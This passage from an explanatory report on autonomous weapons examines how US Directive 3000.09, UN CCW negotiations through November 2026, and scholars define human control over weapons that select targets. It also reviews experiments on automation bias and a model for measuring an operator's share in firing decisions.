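| Patriot, semiautomatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine recommends, operator decides | Machine, after the operator's order | In |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | People and their sensors, then the missile's seeker | Mostly people | Person | Machine steers to the target | In until launch |
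| Loitering munition that hunts by itself | Machine, in an area people chose | Machine | Machine, for a type of target people chose | Machine | Out, unless it has a working link |
| Target-proposing program | Mostly machine | Mostly machine | Machine proposes, person decides | People, with other weapons | In |

Patriot's two modes differ only in who makes the decision, and the operator relies on the computer's analysis in both.

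The homing missile and the target-proposing program are both "in the loop" systems, but they divide the work between people and machines in nearly opposite ways. People do most of the thinking for the missile and leave only the final steering to it. The program does most of the searching and analysis, and people carry out the attack. After a wrong strike, an investigator would check the seeker if the missile was used, or the data behind the proposal if the program was used.

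Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they attack, vary in how much they involve a human operator. Some send video to an operator, who picks the target, while Israel's Harpy looks for enemy radars by itself. The Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021) places Harpy between the usual categories, because crews commonly launch it with a specific, limited objective but it can stay in the air for up to two and a half hours.

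### The American definitions

The most influential official categories are those of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They turn on who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
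- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon system is an autonomous one that lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The categories of semi-autonomous, autonomous and supervised autonomous weapons correspond only loosely to in, out of and on the loop. Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon can be autonomous even if someone can stop it. The semi-autonomous category is broad. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank those an operator has selected, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage.

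Homing missiles that find their target after launch are also semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. A missile fired at a lone warship in open sea easily meets this condition, but the same missile fired into a busy strait may not.

A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a given model, however precisely the software can recognise that model. So a weapon sent to destroy four tanks that an officer has picked out is semi-autonomous, but one sent to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous.

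The meaning of "select" has been unclear for years. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem defining autonomous weapons*, asked whether it means anything more than "detect". The directive's present glossary defines selection as identifying a target "for engagement". But a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify potential targets, so the difference between it and an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the weapon decides which potential targets become actual ones. If the person only presses a button, the difference is small. Gubrud (2015) criticised an earlier version of the directive because it exempted weapons classed as semi-autonomous, including ones meant to kill people, from the special approval that autonomous weapons needed.

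A defence official added to the confusion in 2026 by telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, had already called this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He pointed out that American policy does not require a human in the loop. If the phrase means that a person approves each engagement, Horowitz is right, because the policy defines and permits weapons that can engage without further human intervention. The official's claim is defensible only in the loose sense that some person always decides to use the weapon.

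### The dispute of 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order led to an argument over whether the categories still fit weapons that depend on AI.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that people applying the definition of "autonomous weapon system" wrongly focus on the drone or missile, because the important choices increasingly happen in the software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and times strikes. Such software is already central in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions and a single small drone can require three to six people. Bondar and Mande expect the software to select and engage targets without an operator soon, and they want the term to cover any agent that can do so, whether it runs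 inside a munition or on a computer at headquarters.

The directive leaves a gap because it does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets inside a missile battery is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but one that ranks them for a headquarters may fall outside the directive entirely, unless lawyers read "weapon system" broadly enough to include it.

The CSIS paper describes its remedy in two inconsistent ways. Its proposed definition would cover only software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a program that waits for a person's approval would still be left out. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would bring in those programs and perhaps also a good deal of ordinary intelligence and supply software. They are also inconsistent about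 drones, writing first that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes keeping the three categories but defining them more clearly, starting with "specific target group". In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

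At 30 km/h, a tank covers 10 km in 20 minutes. If the formation broke up just after the aircraft saw it, 20 minutes later its tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, possibly among tanks that nobody had selected. Because the tanks have moved, a drone that attacks any tank it finds there is in practice attacking a type of target within an area, which changes its category under the directive to autonomous.

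Tan's clarification would help with weapons of this kind, and Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters of the current text meant it to adapt to new technology. The clarification alone would not settle how to treat software that never fires, and on that question Bondar and Mande have the better case. A third approach is to focus more on requirements for particular functions and less on the category. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft would require, among other things, a means of stopping a system and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

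### Three hard cases

An operator is on the loop when a defence system will fire unless the operator stops it. Suppose the system will fire in four seconds. If the operator takes one second to notice the warning and another to press the stop button, two seconds are left to assess the track. According to Sharkey, people who have to think this fast settle on the first interpretation and ignore whatever is missing from the screen. An operator with no earlier reason for doubt will probably let the system fire nearly every time.

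The four seconds can still be enough for an operator who already knows what to look for and has done most of the thinking. If an air controller warned the operator a minute earlier that a friendly jet with a broken transponder would approach from the north, the operator can recognise it and press the button in time.

If the same operator had four seconds to *approve* the shot rather than veto it, they would be in the loop but would know no more about the target. The only change would be that hesitating could let a missile hit the ship, instead of letting the system shoot down a friendly jet.

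An operator who must approve each target a program proposes is in the loop, even if they approve every one. If the program proposes 100 targets and five are wrong, all five attacks go ahead with this operator's approval, just as they would if the program could fire by itself. An American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, concluded that someone who approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment" over the use of force.

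An operator who approves every proposed target may be careless, or the proposals may all have been good. Supervisors could check whether the operator is paying attention by mixing in a few proposals they know to be wrong. Requiring approval has some value even when the operator is inattentive, because he or she can still stop approving targets when news of a ceasefire arrives. However, inattentive approval does not improve the choice of individual targets.

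A commander may order an attack without ever seeing the target. For example, the commander might send a loitering munition to attack one type of air-defence radar within a square of desert four kilometres across, between 2:00 and 2:30 in the morning. Nobody can recall the munition once it is launched. Before launch, the staff study recent images, establish that nobody lives in the area, check that no friendly unit has such a radar, and consider what else an explosion might damage.

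On every scale in this section, the commander is less involved than the operator who approves everything. The operator is in the loop and at Sharkey's level 3, and their system is semi-autonomous if the program is part of a weapon. The commander is out of the loop and at level 5, and their weapon is autonomous because a type of radar is not a specific target group. Yet the commander has considered whether the target is military, who might be nearby and how much harm the attack could do. An operator who presses the button by reflex has considered none of this, so more human judgement has gone into the commander's attack, even though no one watched it.

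Wood defends this kind of control with the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72°F controls its temperature all day without approving each adjustment. If they forget that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room, they have neglected a duty but still control the thermostat. By the same reasoning, a commander who draws the area far too large is still in control but uses that control badly, so limits set beforehand allow careful judgement without guaranteeing it.

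They also become less useful as time passes. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour, so the staff would need to know about traffic up to 30 km outside the square. That distance falls to 5 km for a five-minute window and rises to 150 km for Harpy's two and a half hours, and no staff could be confident about everything within 150 km. Sharkey's demand that someone be able to react to changes after planning is therefore a strong objection to Harpy's window but a weak one to a five-minute window. A working abort link would help in either case, if someone is watching and can tell that the situation has changed.

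The degree of human involvement differs from the quality of human control. An engineer can usually determine the degree of involvement from a weapon's design and settings, which show whose action it requires. To judge the quality of control, an investigator has to find out what those people knew when they decided and whether they had a real chance to decide otherwise.

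## What counts as enough human control, and what governments have agreed

In 2013 Article 36, a small British campaign group, began pressing governments to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase caught on at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats mostly agreed that people should control such weapons, though they could not agree on how to define them. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a later UN draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". All three phrases concern the quality of human control more than a person's place in the loop. They differ in how much they require of the operator at the console and of the commander who sets the limits.

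### Meaningful human control

Article 36 did not define "meaningful" at first. Roff and Moyes supply some of the detail in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats. Their first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Their second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. An operator who approves every proposed target by reflex therefore lacks meaningful control, despite being in the loop.

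Roff and Moyes then list what improves human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable, and transparent enough for its users to find out why it acted as it did. Users need accurate information about the result they want, how the technology works and the surroundings it will operate in. A person must act in time, and timely intervention must be possible. The people involved must also know that they will be held accountable for what happens.

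The condition about acting in time affects commanders most, because someone must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. For example, a captain might check the day's expected flights in the morning and then set a Phalanx gun to automatic. Delays and diversions may make the flight list wrong by the afternoon, and the captain then has to check again or take the gun off automatic.

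Roff and Moyes are more lenient about intervention than the slogan suggests. They let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system or process to intervene instead of a person. An automatic cut-out that stops a gun from firing towards a neighbouring ship could therefore count. This makes the standard usable for close-in defence, but a weapon could then meet the intervention condition even when no person can stop it.

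Much depends on what counts as an "individual attack". In the law of armed conflict, an attack is an act of violence against an adversary, in offence or defence, so firing at a missile can be one. But if twelve missiles arrive within a minute, the ship's response could be one attack or twelve. No crew can give much thought to each of twelve attacks, but if the response is a single attack, an order at the start of the raid might be enough. By the same reasoning, someone could treat a loitering munition's whole flight of two and a half hours as one attack. Roff and Moyes distinguish attacks from operational and strategic planning, which limits how far the term can be stretched, but they set no maximum time or area. They also want control to be established before a war, through weapon design and training, and enforced afterwards through accountability.

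They concede that the word "meaningful" mainly shows that people have yet to define the standard, and that where to draw the line will be a political decision. The lack of a definition helped the phrase spread, but also let governments endorse it while meaning different things.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". American officials deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". A person can steer a bomb to its target without considering whether to attack it, and a commander can think hard before firing a homing missile at a warship but be unable to steer it afterwards. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American delegation explained that "appropriate" was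 a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every situation.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. The American delegation argued that someone who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgement, which is nearly the same as Roff and Moyes's second premise. The two sides differ more over what follows from this. Campaigners want a minimum that states could enforce against one another, whereas the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon's own officials judge each case.

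The directive's other requirements are more specific. Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Operators must have training, a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not oblige an operator to approve each target.

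New autonomous weapons also need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, that tests are realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

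Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. Two are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel. A third exemption applies to most ship and base defences. It covers *operator-supervised* autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets in local defence. These weapons must be intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks, which arrive very fast or in very large numbers, and must be protecting an installation or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing.

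A Phalanx on a crewed destroyer fits the third exemption well, though supervision is the weak point. If a missile enters the gun's range two seconds before it would hit, the supervisor has almost no chance of stopping the first burst. The supervisor has a better chance of stopping a repeated mistake, such as when the El Paso's gun fired again at a drone it had already hit.

The exemption also covers more than missiles. "Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, but the exemption does not require the equipment to be uncrewed, so a crewed aircraft can count as a materiel target. A defence system could therefore qualify for the exemption and still be able to shoot down a friendly pilot.

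In June 2026 the president ordered a revision of the directive, due by 3 September. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the one to rely on.

### A standard that depends on the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They start from the view that people must catch mistakes a machine would miss, remain answerable for breaches of the law, and make the moral decision to use force against people. They think leaving that decision to a machine would violate human dignity.

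The first of these remains important even if machines become more accurate than soldiers on average. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into classifying a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. A person would hardly ever make either mistake, so a human check can catch some errors even when the software makes fewer errors than people overall. The person must have enough time and information to notice them.

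In their model, the control required depends on what the weapon attacks, where it does so and how it works. By default, people must keep a high level of control over choosing and engaging targets. States can agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, as long as people can still perform all three roles. A supervisor with a veto, the fourth level in their version of Sharkey's scale, may be enough for defence against incoming munitions. Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German gun that protects bases, are defences of this kind, and their autonomy has met little objection at international talks. Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting munition, fits the same broad definition of an autonomous weapon, but it can circle for up to nine hours, and civilians may enter the area in that time.

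This handles missile defence much better than Sharkey's original guidelines do. But an exception would have to apply to a specific use, such as firing at objects above a certain speed, because an exception for the Patriot battery as a whole would also cover its use against aircraft.

The model is harder to put into practice because states must first agree on the exceptions. Until they do, the strict default would apply even to guns that navies have carried since about 1980, and few navies would accept leaving their ships unprotected during the negotiations.

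### "Context-appropriate" control

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group met formally for 30 days.

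The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version dated 18 December 2025, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. To achieve this, the draft says states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. There should also be a way to deactivate it in time "and/or" a mechanism for it to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

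Nearly all of these measures fall to designers, commanders and their staffs. The draft provides for operators to have training and understandable displays, but they need not approve or even watch an engagement. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall could comply by destroying itself after a set time. The commander who sends such a munition into an empty square of desert for half an hour would have little difficulty meeting these measures. They do not apply to the operator who approves every proposed target by reflex, because a system that always needs approval is not a LAWS.

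The standards compare as follows:

| Standard | The operator | The commander |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, according to Roff and Moyes | Understands the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, with some means of timely intervention | Starts the attack on information that is still relevant, and answers for the result |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment, in Directive 3000.09 | Has training, a clear display and a way to switch functions on and off | Uses the weapon with care and within the law, for an intended time and area |
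| Context-appropriate judgement and control, in the December 2025 draft | Has training and an understandable display | Limits targets, time, area and number of engagements, within a responsible chain of command |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model | Keeps a high level of control over targets by default, but may only supervise with a veto in missile defence | Relies on less control only for uses on which states have agreed |

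Diplomats also disagreed about where in the draft the control requirement belonged. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how In den Bosch moved it from the section on existing humanitarian law to the one on obligations specific to LAWS. In the humanitarian law section, the requirement could be read as restating duties that states already have. Moving it makes it look more like an additional rule, which governments that consider existing law sufficient have reason to resist.

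### What the group agreed in September

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026, and the group adopted its final report the following night. The French delegate said during discussion of the draft that the text is not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, so the result is an accord only in a limited sense. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* described it as the first global accord on autonomous weapons.

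The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, gives the chair's reasons for the late changes. The chair, In den Bosch, removed a paragraph about manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. In another paragraph, the chair replaced a requirement to ensure that people understand the weapons with one to ensure that the weapons *can* be understood. The new requirement is easier to satisfy, because a good manual can make a weapon understandable even if the crew has never read it.

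Switzerland called the text a minimum basis for going further, and Austria regretted losing the paragraph on manufacturing. The British delegate thought the revisions had made the draft clearer and more concise. A week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Campaigners told World Radio Switzerland that the United States, Russia and their allies had worked to weaken the text all week, and that it left out weapons designed to strike people.

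The name of the standard changed too. On the final day, delegates referred to "control and human judgment", without "meaningful" or "context-appropriate". In that phrase, "human" clearly describes the judgement but may not describe the control. Earlier that week, the side events listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, had included a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The September text has no general exemption for defensive weapons. A few hours before its adoption, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. On this reading, Phalanx is a LAWS because it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, even though its job is to protect a ship. Patriot would also be one, even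 while its crew approves every shot, because it still has an automatic mode. Under the December draft, a weapon could already count as "lethal" even when used only to destroy objects.

Much like the Pentagon, In den Bosch also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked out and a whole class of target. An automatic gun set to fire at anything approaching at high speed selects targets from a class, so it clearly meets the definition.

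Classifying a weapon as a LAWS does not make it illegal. If a ship's gun were classified as one, the navy would mainly have to meet the requirements on control, testing and accountability. A navy that already limits when the gun is in automatic mode and what it may shoot at would meet many of them. States may still exclude some types of system, a possibility the December draft expressly left open.

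At the same session, Türkiye recorded a narrow interpretation of the paragraph on control. It said the paragraph permits autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. It also said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Türkiye could accept the report on this understanding and Austria could accept it as the basis for a treaty, so the September consensus was on the report's wording more than on what that wording requires.

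### The Red Cross, Britain, China and Russia

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wanted to add two limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

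The other limit would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Unlike a missile, a civilian bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers and then return to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. The December draft had restricted the weapons to "military objects", but that provision was gone by July.

Missile defence complies with both of the ICRC's limits. Tanks and warships have crews, so the ban on targeting people must depend on what the weapon's sensors look for rather than on whether anyone is inside the target. The ICRC's rules would therefore also allow an automatic battery to fire at military aircraft. They would prohibit using it against airliners, but they would not prevent it from mistaking an airliner for a bomber. To prevent such mistakes, the ICRC relies on the draft's requirements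 of predictability, reliability and human control. The ICRC considered the July draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty, even without the ICRC's two additions.

Britain used to define autonomous weapons so narrowly that no existing system qualified. Its defence ministry reserved the term for machines able to understand "higher level intent", and a House of Lords committee called this definition out of step with other countries. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy on military AI, the ministry instead called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either real-time supervision or limits set beforehand could satisfy this, so Britain accepts operational oversight alone as a form of control. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High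 Contracting Parties*, the British delegate wanted a new mandate that would preserve the September consensus and continue to draw on legal, military and technical experts.

China distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper for the talks. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, kills indiscriminately, can learn to exceed what people expect of it, and is one that nobody can stop once it has started. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, any weapon with a working off switch falls outside the category, and few armed forces would want an indiscriminate weapon that they could not stop. At the preparatory meeting, China supported developing rules further within the CCW under a mandate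 acceptable to everyone, but did not specify whether the rules should be binding.

Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm by helping forces comply with humanitarian law. Russia considers human control important for compliance but wants each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. Austria warned against this soon afterwards, because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. If Russia's view prevailed, a government could declare that an order given days earlier was sufficient control, and other states would have no agreed test for disputing it.

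### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the Seventh Review Conference, which could have turned the September text into the basis for treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published its count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

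In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. The two counts measure slightly different things, so the rise to 98 may overstate how many governments changed their minds. Neither number could decide the matter under the consensus rule.

The United States opposed a treaty mandate and favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. After negotiating into the early hours of 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

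Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and said the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss foreign ministry's announcement alongside a much more critical press report, in which Stop Killer Robots calls the result disappointing and the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners also objected that the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

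The Swiss are probably right that the governments present would not have agreed to a stronger mandate, but calling this one "significant" is generous. The group had already spent three years formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It will now spend two years writing the instrument itself, with its nature still undecided. The new task is more concrete because delegates will have to settle on provisions, including what "control and human judgment" requires and whether any defensive systems should be exempt. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve none of the disagreements. A mandate to draft partly answers that objection, but the same governments can still block each provision.

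A government that wants only voluntary rules can take part in the drafting until 2028 and then refuse to make the result binding. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, although Russia has called moving the subject to other forums counterproductive. Coalitions of states banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban.

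## Tactical oversight by the operator at the console

To control an engagement, an operator needs time to judge the track, information that does not come from the machine, knowledge of how the machine fails, and the power to stop it. Bode and Watts want international law to require much the same. None of these conditions is enough alone. In several of the best-documented accidents, the crew had at least a minute to decide and full authority to hold fire, but still shot down the wrong aircraft.

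### Time, information, understanding and power

Time is the easiest to measure. Bode and Watts collected reported response times, from detection to firing in automatic mode, which were around six seconds for many close-in systems, including the French Crotale, the British Rapier and the Russian Pantsir. The reported time for the S-400, a Russian long-range system that can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, is nine or ten seconds. In six seconds an operator can act on a suspicion they already hold but can hardly form a new one, and extra time helps only if they have something to check.

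To check whether the display is right, an operator needs a second source of information, such as a camera, a flight schedule, a radio call or a neighbouring unit with its own radar. With only the machine's tracks and labels, the operator can check only whether a label fits the rest of the display. Thales, which makes the Crotale, advertises an infrared camera that it says lets the operator distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, or a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. This is the manufacturer's claim, and the camera would be less effective in cloud or at a distance, but it does provide evidence that the radar cannot.

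The Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people, had almost no way to check what they were firing at. Their Tor missile vehicle relied on its own short-range radar and apparently had no overall picture of the civilian traffic. Commanders had warned them several times that cruise missiles were on the way. By the Iranian account, the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to have matched the automatic settings. If so, the operator, rather than the automated system, made the decision to fire.

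Understanding how the machine fails means knowing the specific conditions that cause errors. A general warning that computers make mistakes gives the operator no reason to doubt one track more than another. An operator who knows that the software sometimes labels a friendly jet descending towards the battery as a missile has a reason to hesitate over such a track and can fire promptly at the rest.

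Stopping an engagement requires a working control and the authority to use it, but an officer's willingness to stop one also depends on what happens to people who decide wrongly. A Navy board had blamed the captain of the Stark, who did not fire, and other captains in the Gulf knew this. An officer who expects more blame for holding fire than for a mistaken shot has a strong reason not to stop an engagement, even with the formal power to do so.

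### Experiments on trust and attention

Psychologists have studied automation bias mostly with simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students fly a simple simulation, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. All the students also had gauges that were always correct. When the computer did not flag an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for students without it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. Many did not look at the gauges, although they had time to do so.

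Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. Respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short familiarisation course could make operators more likely to over-rely on AI. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways too. The respondents were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

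People can defer heavily to a machine even when its advice is worthless. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in all. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall which label belonged to one of them and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The images went by so fast that participants had good reason to doubt their memory, as does an operator in a raid. A real system would be right far more often than a random one, so deferring to it would do less damage on average.

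Professional experience and an unhurried setting away from combat do not remove the problem. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from a program (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). These overseers followed advice from a discriminatory program as readily as from a fair one.

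Operators' attention also fades during a watch. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on patrol aircraft missed submarines. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his experiment, in which men watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small regular jumps and, a dozen times in each half hour, make a double jump. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each later one. Mackworth made the task dull on purpose, and a missile operator has more to do, but on most days there is just as little to detect.

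Operators miss more of a machine's failures when its reliability is constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave 24 volunteers two flight tasks to do by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 82 per cent of the computer's failures when its reliability varied, but 33 per cent when it stayed constant. A battery that has labelled tracks correctly for months resembles the constant case, and its crew encounters far fewer failures than the volunteers did.

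### What share of the outcome the operator determines

An operator may also have a good reason to defer. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person adds to what a machine has already determined. It uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an operator fires at a proportion p of tracks, the entropy of the decision, in bits, is

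H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 when the operator fires at half the tracks, which makes the decision hardest to predict, and 0 when the operator always or never fires. The human share of the outcome is then

share = H(decision, given the machine's output) / H(decision)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the machine's recommendation. The share is 0 if the recommendation is enough to predict every shot, and 1 if it does not help at all.

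Suppose 1,000 tracks approach a battery, of which 200 are hostile and 800 friendly. The machine labels 99 per cent of each group correctly, so it labels 206 tracks hostile, of which eight are friendly. The operator, judging by a camera alone, is right 80 per cent of the time.

About 46 of the 206 tracks that the machine labels hostile will look friendly on camera. Around 40 of these really are hostile, because the camera is wrong much more often than the machine. An operator who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore ignore the camera and fire at all 46. For similar reasons, the operator should never fire at a track labelled friendly. The label then determines every shot, so the operator's share is zero, even though the operator looked at the camera each time and approved all 206 shots.

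If the machine is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same operator does best to fire only when the label and the camera both indicate a hostile track, and the share rises to 59 per cent. A third operator has the accurate machine but considers shooting a friendly aircraft ten times as bad as letting a threat through. This operator holds fire whenever the camera disagrees with the label, and the share is 25 per cent.

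| | Accurate machine, all errors equally bad | Poor machine, all errors equally bad | Accurate machine, friendly fire ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks labelled hostile | 206 | 380 | 206 |
| Shots | 206 | 160 | 160 |
| Entropy of the decision | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Entropy left, given the label | 0 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Operator's share | 0% | 59% | 25% |
| Friendly aircraft shot at | 8 | 48 | about 2 |
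| Hostile tracks let through | 2 | 88 | about 42 |

Douer and Meyer's own calculations follow the same pattern, though they use smoothly varying evidence instead of a camera that is simply right or wrong. They compare the *sensitivity* of the person and the machine, meaning how well each can tell a target from a non-target. The human share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if their sensitivity is high and 60 to 80 per cent if it is low. If the person weighs errors very differently from the machine's designers, the share can rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, even when the machine is three times as sensitive.

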